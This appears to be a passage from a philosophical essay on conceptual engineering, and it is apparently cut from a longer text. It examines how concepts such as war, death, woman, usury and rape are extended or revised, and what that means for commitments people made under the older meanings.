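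So the new concept keeps some functions of the old one and damages others, and "sameness of function" doesn't give a single answer. Lawyers could split the concept and use a different term for each purpose, but the voter would still have to ask what her pledge was for. If she wanted to prevent killing, the cyberattack may not break the pledge, but if she wanted to prevent aggression against other countries, it does. She may have wanted both and never had a reason to separate them.

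Cappelen objects that a concept's function is as open to revision as anything else about it. People can change what they use the concept of a family for, at least a little, and still be talking about families. Sharing a function also doesn't guarantee a shared topic. An alliance could replace "war" in its treaty with a list of events that oblige members to help, and the list would do the same job without being about war.

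Sawyer, in *Kinds of Kinds*, argues that a word can keep referring to one social kind while the conditions for belonging to it change. The Vagrancy Act made sleeping rough a crime in Britain in 1824, and Scotland decriminalized it in 1982. Each change altered who counted as a criminal, but the word "criminal" went on referring to the same kind. Such change has limits, because the kind's members before and after must still support many of the same explanations and predictions.

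War is a social kind too. If governments, courts and treaties came to treat cyberattacks as war, then on Sawyer's account they would be wars, and the word "war" would not have changed its subject. Until that happens, the philosopher's answer is false, so at the time of the attack the voter's government had not started a war.

This is the clearest verdict any account gives, but it is a poor guide to what she should value. Someone who wanted criminals punished in 1823 was not thinking of people who slept in doorways. Parliament could change who was a criminal, but it could not make her want the homeless punished. Sawyer's account also covers only social kinds, because nobody can change what makes something a hydrogen atom or, she thinks, what makes a sentence true. On her view, Scharp has introduced new concepts, as chemists did when they gave up phlogiston, rather than revising the concept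 of truth.

**Disputes over how to use a word.** David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people who use a word with different meanings can still have a real disagreement, because each may be arguing that it should be used their way. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. The voter and a government minister might agree about every fact of the cyberattack and still argue over whether it was a war. They would be arguing over which events deserve to be treated as wars.

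On this view, the philosopher has joined a dispute that the voter cares about, without answering her question in its old sense. That seems the best description. Many speakers would protest that they are arguing about war, not about a word, but people can be wrong about what they are doing. The harder problem is that a negotiation needs a standard for a good outcome. The obvious standard is how well each use serves the word's functions, and that brings back the conflicts in the table.

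McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, suggest using the phrase "topic continuity" to track several things at once, including whether speakers will misunderstand each other, whether they can still talk about what mattered to them before, and whether the inferences they used to draw still work. The interests of the people in the conversation determine how much each counts. An interpreter translating old speeches about war may care most about reporting them smoothly, while the voter may care most about the point of her pledge.

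Their proposal lets bad interests count, since someone who liked a racist inference could insist on preserving it. McPherson and Plunkett answer that continuity is only one consideration, and that a proposal can be bad even if it preserves the topic. Changing the subject can also be justified. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, accept that astronomers changed the subject when they redefined "planet", but think they were right to, because the new subject serves science better. A person with a goal has less freedom to change the subject, because doing so means replacing the goal with another.

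### Whether anyone controls what words mean

A good proposal might still fail because nobody can put it into effect. Cappelen thinks speakers have little control over a word's meaning because it depends partly on the word's history, which nobody can change, and on billions of uses by other people. Nobody knows exactly how these combine to fix the word's extension.

Steffen Koch replies that a community has slow, collective control over what its words mean. If enough people use a word as though it had the new meaning, eventually it will. Such a shift can also happen by accident. In Gareth Evans's example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and it came to name the island because Marco Polo misunderstood it and others followed him. Sawyer points to a more direct route for social kinds, which is to change the law or the practice so that the term's extension changes in turn.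 This is hard in the way political reform is, but it needs no theory of meaning.

Others think the worry is misplaced. Mark Pinder observes that people can define a word for local use. In his example, a football pundit announces that she will use "statisticians" for fans who know all the figures but never play, and her listeners understand her. Scharp's proposal needs little more than this, since theorists can adopt his two concepts in their own work. Jennifer Nado imagines a god of semantics who reveals that "marriage" can only refer to the union of a man and a woman. She thinks campaigners for same-sex marriage would rightly carry on, because they wanted people to classify same-sex couples with other married couples, whatever the word meant.

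Nado's point also applies to individuals. The voter can decide what her pledge covers without changing English, and a group that drafts a new pledge can write a definition into it. Promises that people have already made together are harder to deal with. If a million voters signed the pledge in 1995, a definition written today does not settle what they agreed to.

### Adapting a concept when technology disrupts it

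The voter's concept of war had no obvious defect in 1995. Problems arose because states acquired a new way to attack each other. Hopster and Löhr argue that conceptual engineers often respond to problems of this kind, and that they then aim to adapt their concepts so that they keep working, not to improve them.

Their main example is death. By the 1960s mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, although their brains showed no significant activity. Doctors and families did not know whether to count these patients as dead, so it was unclear whether surgeons could take their organs or whether switching off the ventilator would be killing them. Doctors resolved the uncertainty by introducing the concept of brain death, with rules for how to treat patients who met its criteria.

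Hopster and Löhr do not count the concept of brain death as an improvement on what doctors had before ventilators, because nobody needed it then. It improved only on the confusion that ventilators had caused. Its purpose was to let people keep acting on the distinction between the living and the dead.

This comes close to value translation. Someone who believed that surgeons must never take vital organs from the living could apply that rule as long as the heart, lungs and brain failed within minutes of each other. Once ventilators could keep the heart and lungs working after the brain had failed, it was unclear whether such a patient was still living. With the new concept of death, she could apply the rule again.

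But it did so by choosing one of the things "death" had stood for. The Harvard committee that proposed the criteria in 1968 also stated a new purpose, which was to avoid controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Some people, often for religious reasons, believe that a patient whose heart is beating is alive, and New Jersey law lets them refuse a declaration of death based on the brain alone. For them, the new concept broke the rule rather than preserving it.

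The old concept of death also still applied to nearly all deaths after ventilators came into use, but the concept of caloric never applied to anything. Adaptation is therefore a better model for goals that break down in new conditions than for goals that rested on a false theory.

Hopster and Löhr distinguish three kinds of disruption. The first is a gap, where no existing concept fits, as happened with the patients in the case of brain death. In the second, two concepts fit the same thing. A robot that behaves like a loving partner loves its owner if love is a way of behaving, but not if love requires feelings and intentions. In the third, which they call misalignment, a concept seems to fit but works against people's aims. They cite critics of a 2023 open letter on artificial intelligence, who complained that it treated language models as agents and so drew attention away from the responsibility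 of the companies that build them.

In the last two cases, some people want to keep the concept as it is. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank defend the view that love requires more than behaviour, partly because a robot might be a poor substitute for a fuller relationship. But keeping a concept's extension fixed does not always preserve its role. If "war" goes on meaning only armed force, the voter's pledge will cover exactly the acts it covered in 1995, and a government could attack by computer without breaking it.

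## Open texture: extending a concept to cases nobody foresaw

In 1945, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that however carefully people define most words for things in the world, a case may turn up that nothing in the word's past use settles. He called this open texture. For example, the voter who pledged in 1995 never to support a war could not have listed every kind of attack that governments would later invent.

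Waismann imagines an animal that looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. He asks whether we should call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. Watching it for longer would not settle the question, because people have never needed a rule for such an animal. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, point out that speakers assume cats stay roughly cat-sized and do not come back to life, and that open texture often shows when an assumption of this kind fails.

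Waismann was arguing against the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking it. According to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, he reasoned that we cannot check a statement conclusively because we cannot completely define its terms, and we cannot completely define them because we cannot describe every situation in which someone might use them.

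### Why a sharper definition does not help

Open texture differs from vagueness because it concerns cases nobody foresaw. "Tall" is vague because speakers hesitate over men of medium height. These cases are familiar, and a rule can settle them. Shapiro and Roberts suggest counting a man as tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. But astronauts grow by several centimetres in orbit because weightlessness stretches their spines. A man who measures 1.80 metres on Earth may pass the test in space, and the rule does not determine which measurement counts. Its author could add a clause about orbit, but that would not make other unforeseen cases easier to anticipate.

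Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, thinks this is a mistake. Waismann's example of a gigantic cat supports the criticism, since such a cat is not a borderline cat in the way that a man of 1.80 metres is borderline tall. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, avoids the difficulty by saying that a concept has open texture if its definition does not fully cover unexpected questions.

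Kind terms look like an exception to open texture. On Kripke and Putnam's account, "gold" refers to whatever shares the nature of the samples people have called gold, so scientists can discover whether a strange new substance belongs. But Waismann used gold as an example of open texture, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation.

Physicists can now make something close to it. Gold-198 has the same number of protons as ordinary gold and almost exactly the same chemistry, but it is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into mercury in less than three days. Chemists call it gold because they define an element by its number of protons. That definition was partly a choice. Chemists had assumed that all atoms of an element share the same weight and chemical behaviour, until they found samples of lead that behaved alike but differed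 in weight. Kasimir Fajans wanted to count such substances as different elements, while Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy wanted to count them as one. An international committee adopted the single-element view in 1923. The choice has served chemists well, but gold-198 would be useless to someone who wanted gold as a lasting store of wealth.

Dejan Makovec, in a 2025 paper summarised on PhilPeople, argues that open texture splits concepts in unpredictable ways when people try to accommodate new discoveries, and that it is easiest to see where language and classification are standardised, as in law and science. The concept "mother" split when doctors became able to move an embryo from one woman to another. Before that, the woman who supplied the egg also carried the child and, adoption and stepmothers aside, brought it up. In conversation people can explain which woman they mean, but a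 birth certificate has one space for a mother, and under British law she is the woman who gave birth.

Splitting matters more for value translation than cases like the gigantic cat. When a concept splits, two or more candidates remain, and each fits nearly all the old cases. Artificial wombs may cause the next split. Hopster and colleagues observe that taking a child out of one after forty weeks is not quite "giving birth", since birth involves two living beings and this involves only one.

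Shapiro and Roberts think unforeseen cases are easy to deal with once they arise. A community can decide the case one way, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". That is true of most words, but such cases are harder when somebody has already used the word in a rule, a theorem or a promise.

### The truck in the park

The legal philosopher Hart (1958) discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled cases, where a judge need only apply it, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where the judge has to consider what the law ought to be. Ogleznev notes that these cases are less extreme than Waismann's, because people already knew about roller skates. But anyone applying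 a park rule from the 1950s today also has to decide whether it covers electric scooters, which its drafters could not have had in mind.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that a rule's application can be uncertain even in core cases. In his example, a park bans vehicles, and local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller did not find it plain that the rule ought to exclude it, and was not even sure that it was a vehicle in the context of this rule. Fuller thought a judge must ask what the rule is for before knowing what it covers.

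The table applies three readings to four cases. The first reading uses the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", and the other two are each based on a purpose that a council might have had.

| | Ordinary meaning | To keep the park quiet | To keep walkers safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's car | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Memorial truck | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Silent electric scooter | Doubtful | Allowed | Barred |
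| Noisy model aeroplane | Allowed | Barred | Doubtful |

Reading the rule by its purpose gives a more sensible verdict on the truck. But the verdict on the scooter then depends on which purpose the council had, and the council may have had both without ranking them.

Hart later recognised this difficulty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Bix describes how Hart would decide whether a ban on vehicles covers roller skates or toy cars. The judge starts from the plain case, a motor car, and asks whether the new thing is similar enough in the relevant respects. Which respects are relevant depends on the aim of the rule, and Hart held that the aim is itself incomplete. A council that bans vehicles wants peace and quiet, but it has not considered whether to give up some of that quiet for children who enjoy electric toy cars. Whoever settles the question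 makes the aim more definite. If Hart is right, a person who consults the purpose of an old value may find that the purpose has gaps too.

According to a reviewer in the online journal Jotwell, most legal theorists appear to side with Hart against Fuller. The reviewer shared that view when starting Schauer's essay but finished it persuaded by Fuller. Courts have a reason to respect ordinary meaning, because visitors can read the sign but cannot ask the council what it meant. Someone applying a private resolution has no such readers to consider and can go by its purpose. But they may then interpret the purpose to permit whatever they now want to do, as when someone who has sworn off alcohol decides at a wedding that the vow was only meant to stop them drinking alone.

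### The picture frame

The history of the word "polyhedron" suggests that mathematical concepts can have open texture, although Waismann, as Ogleznev reports, thought that the concepts of logic and mathematics have none. A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces always seemed to be 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

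Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue between a teacher and some pupils that first appeared in 1963 and 1964, reconstructs what happened next. It starts from a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which runs as follows for the cube:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. There are now 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1.
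3. Take away the resulting triangles one at a time from the outside. Each step removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total does not change.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Put back the face from the first step, and the total is 2.

A solid picture frame made of four lengths of wood with mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

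Mathematicians could define "polyhedron" so as to exclude the frame, or they could admit the frame and restrict the theorem. One of the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue takes the first approach with every counterexample and calls them monsters. Restricting the theorem to solids without dents or holes is safe but excludes too much, since an L-shaped block has a dent and still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Cauchy's proof suggests restricting it instead to the solids for which every step of the proof works. The theorem holds for those solids, and the frame fails at the first step because nobody can stretch it flat after removing only one face.

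Later mathematicians found a formula that also covers the frame. If no face has a hole in it, the total is 2 minus twice the number of holes through the solid, which for the frame is 2 − 2 = 0.

Barring the picture frame from the polyhedra and restricting Euler's theorem give the same truths in different words. Restricting the theorem is more instructive because it identifies the property that makes the formula work. Lakatos thought that people who offered the frame as a counterexample were stretching a concept that had not previously covered it. Mathematicians can close such a concept with an exact definition, as Turing did for mechanical methods, but whether the definition fits the informal concept is a separate question. The choice between barring the frame and restricting the theorem is harmless only because everybody wanted a true theorem. Few values have an equivalent of Cauchy's proof,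 which shows exactly where the new case differs from the old ones.

### The silver bird

Most words are extended to new cases without a formal ruling or a proof. The philosopher Mark Wilson's 1982 paper *Predicate Meets Property* illustrates this with imaginary islanders who have never seen an aircraft. If they first see one in the air, they call it a great silver bird. If they first find one on the ground in the jungle, with its crew living inside, they call it a great silver house. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have, and nobody notices that they have made a decision.

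Suppose the islanders also believe that nobody may harm a bird and that nobody may enter a house uninvited. If they first saw the aircraft flying and called it a bird, they may climb into it but not strip its metal. If they found it in the jungle and called it a house, they may strip its metal but not climb in. The aircraft, their values and their earlier use of both words are the same in the two stories, but their duties differ because of where they were when it arrived.

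The story is invented, but it suggests a test for real cases. When a concept seems simply to have grown, we can ask whether it would have grown the same way if the new cases had arrived in a different order. If not, the earlier concept did not require the extension, however natural it feels now. The test is hard to carry out because it means guessing how people would have reacted to a different history. But it at least gives us a reason to doubt an extension that nobody remembers choosing.

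### Death after the ventilator

Ventilators kept the hearts of some patients beating after their brains had stopped working. We can describe what doctors and legislators then did as discovering what death had always been, extending the old concept to a case it did not settle, or replacing that concept.

The Harvard committee's 1968 report reads least like a discovery. It proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death and set out tests for it. The patient must not respond to anything, even pain, and must not move, breathe unaided or show reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result. Doctors were to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition. The report gave practical reasons for the change, including the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy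 over obtaining organs for transplant. It did not argue that these patients lack something that living people must have. It also advised doctors to declare death before switching off the ventilator, so that nobody could accuse them of disconnecting a living patient.

In 1981 a US presidential commission argued that a living body is an integrated whole, that the brain does the integrating, and that once the brain has stopped working, a ventilator only hides the loss of that integration. On this account death is a single event that doctors can detect in two ways. The commission recommended the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most states have adopted in some form. Under the act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped.

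If the commission was right, a body without a working brain should soon fail, even on a ventilator. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which the heart kept beating for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. One boy's heart was still beating after more than 14 years, and he had grown during that time. Such bodies digest food, heal wounds and fight infections. In 2025 a hospital in Atlanta kept Adriana Smith, a pregnant woman who had been declared brain-dead, on a ventilator for about four months until doctors delivered her son.

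Another presidential body, the President's Council on Bioethics, accepted in 2008 that integration could not justify the brain criterion. Most of its members kept the criterion but gave a new reason for it, that a living organism must be able to engage with its surroundings, for example by being conscious or breathing. This is strong evidence against the discovery reading, because when the theory that supposedly revealed the nature of death failed, its supporters changed the theory and kept the same boundary.

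Defenders of the brain criterion have an argument that does not depend on integration. If a machine kept blood circulating through a headless body, few people would say that the person was still alive, even if the body healed its wounds as Shewmon's patients did. But that intuition seems to be about the death of the person, while Shewmon's evidence is about the death of the organism. Nobody had reason to separate the two before ventilators, and anyone who separates them now has to say which one a given rule was about.

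The criteria in use or under discussion also draw different lines:

| Patient | Loss of circulation | Loss of all brain function | Loss of brain-stem function | Permanent loss of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brain function, on a ventilator | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Brain stem destroyed, some activity above it | Alive | Alive | Dead | Disputed |
| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |

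Doctors in the United Kingdom test for the third criterion, so a patient of the second kind could be declared dead in London but not in New York. Some philosophers support the fourth criterion, but it is not the law anywhere.

In December 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where they could reject that diagnosis on religious grounds. She went through puberty there, and after her heart stopped in 2018 she was given a second death certificate, dated more than four years after the first.

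The American act has also become hard to apply as written. Its standard for brain death is the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but in many patients who meet the bedside criteria, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, still releases a hormone that controls how much water the kidneys retain. That looks like a brain function. In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies advised that doctors may declare death even so. This advice is sensible if consciousness and breathing are what count, but it does not fit the act's wording.

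The older criterion is disputed too. Around 2020, American surgeons began to use a method of organ recovery in which they wait until the donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, clamp the arteries to the brain, and then restart circulation in the rest of the body. The American College of Physicians called for a pause in 2021, partly because it is not obvious that circulation has stopped irreversibly if surgeons can restart it. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to revise the act but suspended the work in 2023 because its members could not agree.

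Extension by decision best describes what happened in 1968. The old concept did not settle the new cases, since heartbeat and brain function had never been separated for long enough to matter, and the committee settled them in the way that suited hospitals. For people who already identified life with a beating heart, the decision replaced the concept rather than extending it. Wilson's story suggests why the decision may feel like a discovery to those who grew up with it. The first such patients doctors studied usually lost their heartbeat within days, which made it natural to see them as already dead. If the first had been a boy who grew for 14 years or a woman who carried a child, doctors might have called such patients alive and profoundly disabled.

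A later extension of a concept will bind people who agreed to something under an earlier one. In July 2025 three doctors proposed in the New York Times that the definition of death should also cover irreversibly comatose patients on life support, which would make more organs available. Someone who signed a donor card in 2000 agreed to give organs after death. If a legislature adopted the proposal, the card's wording would cover a condition its signer had no reason to count as death. Officials could ask everyone on the register which conditions they meant to include, though many would be considering the question for the first time.

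## Revising social and normative concepts for moral ends

The committee that proposed brain death in 1968 had a practical aim, which its new definition served. Some philosophers think people should openly choose certain concepts to serve moral aims. Sally Haslanger made the best-known proposal of this kind.

### Asking what a concept is for

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three questions someone might mean by "What is gender?" They may want to know what people have in mind when they use the word, or what kind of thing, if any, people apply it to. Or they may be asking what they want the concept for, and which concept would serve that purpose best. Haslanger later called this third kind of inquiry "ameliorative". Facts alone can't settle an ameliorative question, because part of the answer is a decision about what deserves attention.

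Haslanger wanted concepts that would help people fight injustice between the sexes and between racial groups, so she defined both gender and race by social position. In simplified form, someone is a woman if three conditions hold:

1. Other people regularly see or imagine them as having bodily features that are taken as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. The dominant beliefs of their society mark people with those features as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate.
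3. This contributes to their being subordinate in at least one respect.

The definition of a man is the same as that of a woman, except that it refers to a male's role instead of a female's and to privilege instead of subordination. A group is racialized if its members' features are taken as evidence of ancestry in some region and lead to either subordination or privilege. On this definition, the Irish and the Italians were once races in the United States and no longer are.

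Haslanger accepts that if sexism ended there would be no women, though there would be as many females as before, and thinks feminists should work towards that day. This makes some goals hard to restate, such as wanting women to be men's equals in every respect. Under the new definition nobody could be both a woman and men's equal, so the goal has to become either ending the subordination or securing equality for female people. Both call for much the same action now, but only the second would leave something to protect once the subordination had ended.

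Haslanger sets two conditions for giving an existing word a new meaning. The word's central functions should stay the same, which is her version of topic continuity. The change should also be politically defensible, given its aims, its effects and who is proposing it. She kept the word "woman" because a new technical term would not lead readers to reconsider how they think of themselves. But she added that she would use a different word if others were determined to have this one.

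### Disputes over the definition of "woman"

In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) objects that the definition leaves out many trans women. A trans woman meets it if others take her to have female features and treat her worse for it, but not if they take her for a man or accept her as a woman without supposing anything about her body.

Jenkins proposes two concepts of equal standing. Gender as class is close to Haslanger's definition. Under gender as identity, someone has a female gender identity if their inner "map" is formed to guide a person classed as a woman through the social and physical realities typical of that class. Jenkins thinks feminists need both. An employer who won't hire women discriminates against anyone the employer takes for a woman, while someone who thinks of herself as a woman may not apply at all if she has absorbed low expectations of women. Jenkins would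 reserve the word "woman" for the identity concept, because using it for the class concept would further marginalise trans women.

Jenkins takes it as a premise, and does not argue, that trans women are women. Other philosophers reject that premise. Alex Byrne holds that "woman" in its standard sense means "adult human female", as Dembroff (2021) reports in a reply that contrasts the word's dominant meanings with "resistant" ones. The three proposals agree about most people and differ over the following cases:

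| Person | Haslanger's 2000 definition | Jenkins's identity concept | Adult human female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, identifies as a woman, no disadvantage linked to her sex | Not a woman | Woman | Woman |
| Trans woman whom others take to be female and treat worse for it | Woman | Woman | Not a woman |
| Trans woman whom others take to be a man | Not a woman | Woman | Not a woman |
| Trans man whom others take to be female and treat worse for it | Woman | Not a woman | Woman |

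Some philosophers combine the criteria. Kirk-Giannini argues that a person's gender is determined by their gender identity if they have one, and by their social position otherwise. Jennifer Saul explored the view that "woman" means different things in different contexts, but worried that it fails to do justice to trans women's claims. In *‘Woman’ as a Politically Significant Term*, Diaz-Leon defends a version that she thinks avoids this problem.

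Haslanger's definitions also depart from ordinary use. In *What Good Are Our Intuitions?*, her 2006 exchange with Saul, Haslanger argued that an analysis meant to expose mistaken beliefs about a social kind will sound wrong to people who hold those beliefs. Speakers may misunderstand the nature of what they refer to, as with Putnam's "water". Saul objected that ordinary speakers do not use "woman" to imply subordination, and that a definition should allow for women who are not subordinated.

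Haslanger (2013), in *Race, Intersectionality, and Method*, compares three words. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and scientists kept the word after finding that atoms have parts. People stopped calling anyone a "witch" once they learned that nobody had supernatural powers. They kept "monarch" after learning that royal power rests on custom rather than divine right. Haslanger thinks "race" is like "monarch", because the groups it picks out still matter socially although biology does not unify them. For gender, she conceded that Saul had raised an open question and that she lacked the empirical research to settle it. Her definition of gender therefore remains a recommendation, not yet shown to capture what people already mean.

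Haslanger also conceded to Jenkins, in a 2020 chapter of the volume that Burgess and colleagues edited, that the exclusion of some women was a mistake. She still thinks that her definitions describe how the dominant system classifies people, but she does not consider them adequate replacements for the everyday concepts.

The dispute shows how much an ameliorative inquiry depends on who is conducting it. Jenkins argues that Haslanger reached the wrong result because she did not count trans women among the "we" whose purposes guide the inquiry. Someone who rejects Jenkins's premise can likewise argue that the inquiry should start from the purposes of people who need a word for the female sex. The method can show which concept suits a given set of purposes, but not which set to adopt.

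### Persuasive and reforming definitions

Moral philosophers were studying deliberate redefinition long before anyone called it conceptual engineering. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which change what a word describes but keep its emotional force, and so redirect people's attitudes. In an example that ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells, one speaker says that a friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated and his conversation is crude. The other replies that the friend has a deeper culture than most people because he is imaginative and original. The second speaker is trying to transfer the admiration that goes with the word "culture" from education to imagination.

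Stevenson thought that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, but Oya (2021), in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, points out that one can accept his analysis of persuasive definitions without sharing that view. The analysis requires only that a word can keep its evaluative charge when what it describes changes.

Stevenson did not think every persuasive definition was a trick. In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1997) looks for a test that separates the fair ones from the misleading ones. An earlier proposal counted a definition as fair if it settled only borderline cases and had a theory behind it. Aberdein objects that a speaker could use the theory to create the borderline cases. He instead requires the speaker to make clear that the definition depends on a theory and to justify using the old word for the new idea. Haslanger's definitions pass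 because she announces that they are revisions and gives her reasons, but a campaigner who used them in a leaflet without explanation would fail.

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson held that a defined meaning is relevant to the original one if people who understand the definition can say everything they want to say with it, without ever needing the old sense. Jenkins's objection amounts to saying that the 2000 definition fails this test, because a feminist who has fully understood it still needs to talk about women who are not subordinated, or whom other people do not see as women.

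Richard Brandt (1979) proposed "reforming definitions" for moral language as a whole. He thought the ordinary senses of "good" and "right" were too unclear to be worth analyzing. He suggested replacing the question "Is this good?" with "Would it be rational to want this?", where a rational desire is one that would survive repeated and vivid reflection on all the relevant facts. On his account, an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society where they expected to spend their lives.

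For example, a student might want to be a surgeon only because her father sneered at every other profession. If the desire fades when she thinks hard about where it came from and what surgeons do all day, it was irrational, and on Brandt's definition the career was not good for her. The definition keeps the role of "good" in guiding choice and gives people a way to investigate what is good, but it may not preserve all of the old judgements. If a cruel man's wish to humiliate his rivals outlasted all reflection, it would count as rational, yet people would still want to ask whether what he wanted was good. By Stevenson's test, that is a reason to doubt the definition. Sennett makes a different objection in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, that Brandt's account of which desires are rational is unworkable as it stands.

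### Usury

"Usury" now means lending at an excessive rate of interest. For medieval Christian lawyers, it meant asking for anything beyond the sum lent. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial. Thomas Aquinas argued that money, like wine, is used up when it is used. He concluded that a lender who asks for repayment and a fee for the use of the money sells the same thing twice, like someone who sells a man wine and then charges him for drinking it.

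The definition of usury changed in small steps. Canon lawyers allowed a lender to claim compensation if late repayment caused a loss, and called this *interesse*, the origin of the English word "interest". Some then allowed compensation for profit the lender could have made with the money during the loan. As trade grew, nearly every lender could have invested the money instead and so could claim this compensation. At each step the lawyers could say they had left the rule against usury untouched, because compensation for a loss had never counted as usury.

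English law instead set a limit on interest, which changed repeatedly. An act of 1545 allowed rates of up to 10 per cent, so a loan at 8 per cent was lawful until Parliament banned all interest in 1552. An act of 1571 described all usury as a sin but reserved its severe penalties for rates above 10 per cent, and lenders who charged 10 per cent or less forfeited only the interest. A later act made 8 per cent the legal maximum from 1625, but the limit fell to 6 per cent in 1651, which made a loan at 8 per cent unlawful again. Parliament abolished the limits in 1854.

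The word and the condemnation lasted throughout, and almost nobody in any century defended usury under that name, but the word came to cover far fewer loans. Whether the rule still serves its original purpose depends on what that purpose was. If it was to stop the rich exploiting people in need, a limit on rates still serves it, and may serve it better than a ban that leaves the poor with no lawful lender. But the new definition abandons Aquinas's view that charging for the use of money is unjust in itself, which makes a loan at 1 per cent as unjust as one at 40. Medieval writers held both views, and had little reason to separate them while most borrowers were poor.

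### The FBI's definition of rape

From the late 1920s the FBI's national crime statistics defined rape as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". This excluded male victims, oral and anal penetration, and penetration with an object. By 2010 many states had broader laws. The national tables omitted Chicago's figures because its police used Illinois's broader definition.

After a long campaign by women's organisations, the government announced a new definition of rape in January 2012, and it took effect in 2013. It covers any penetration of the vagina or anus with a body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, without the victim's consent. It applies to victims of either sex and does not mention force.

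The FBI went on publishing estimates under the old definition for several years so that readers could follow the trend. These are its estimates of rapes reported to the police:

| Year | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | Not available |
| 2013 | 82,109 | 113,695 |

For 2013, the new definition gives a figure 38 per cent higher than the old definition does. Comparing the old figure for 2012 with the new one for 2013 would suggest that reported rape had risen by a third, when by a constant measure it had fallen by almost 4 per cent. A government that had promised in 2012 to reduce the number would have kept its promise if the 2013 figure used the old definition, but broken it if the figure used the new one. The difference is visible because reported rapes were counted under both definitions. People rarely keep such a double count when they revise a moral concept,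 and nobody kept one for usurers.

When the FBI revised its definition of rape, it dropped the heading "forcible rape" but kept the word "rape", which carried the same condemnation. The word came to cover more cases, whereas "usury" came to cover fewer. If the definition had always protected a person's right to refuse sex, the revision did not change the interest protected. The old definition only partly fits that reading because it covered only female victims and required force, although men have the same right and a person can be unwilling without being forced. For centuries rape law had also protected a family's stake in a daughter's or wife's chastity, and the restriction to female victims looks like a remnant of that.

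### Uncovering a meaning or changing it

In a 2020 chapter, Haslanger distinguishes two kinds of amelioration. In epistemic amelioration, people come to better understand what their concept already covered. In semantic amelioration, they change what it covers. She thinks the two are sometimes compatible. What "rape" conveys has changed, she writes, but people who did not count a husband forcing sex on his wife as rape were also wrong about what rape is.

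In 1991 English judges had to decide whether a husband could be guilty of raping his wife. Under a doctrine that the judge Matthew Hale had stated in the seventeenth century, a wife consented to sex by marrying and could not withdraw her consent. A man convicted of attempting to rape his wife appealed on this ground, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction. If the judges had changed the meaning of "rape", they had punished him for something that was not a crime when he did it. The Court of Appeal had said that it was removing a fiction, not creating an offence, and in 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he could have foreseen the result.

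The judges' view is persuasive because the law already treated lack of consent as the essence of the offence, and Hale's doctrine depended on a false claim about what wives had consented to. Without that claim, nothing justified the exception. The FBI's change similarly followed from an aim that most state laws had already adopted. But the law once had other aims, and replacing them was a real change. So a revision can uncover what follows from a purpose people already hold, even if they came to hold it only by changing their minds. Each step of the compensation argument for interest seems to do this, yet the result was to allow what the original rule was meant to forbid.

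This gives someone with an old commitment a practical question to ask. A merchant who had sworn never to practise usury might be offered 5 per cent on a loan to a wealthy shipowner. He could ask whether he had sworn for the sake of poor borrowers or because he agreed with Aquinas, and he would not need a ruling on what "usury" now meant.

### Who has the authority to revise

Legal authority over a word is limited. The FBI could decide what its own tables counted, but its announcement did not change any state's criminal law. When the English Parliament set the 8 per cent limit, it included a clause stating that nothing in the act allowed usury as a matter of religion or conscience, so it claimed authority over the courts but not over the moral concept.

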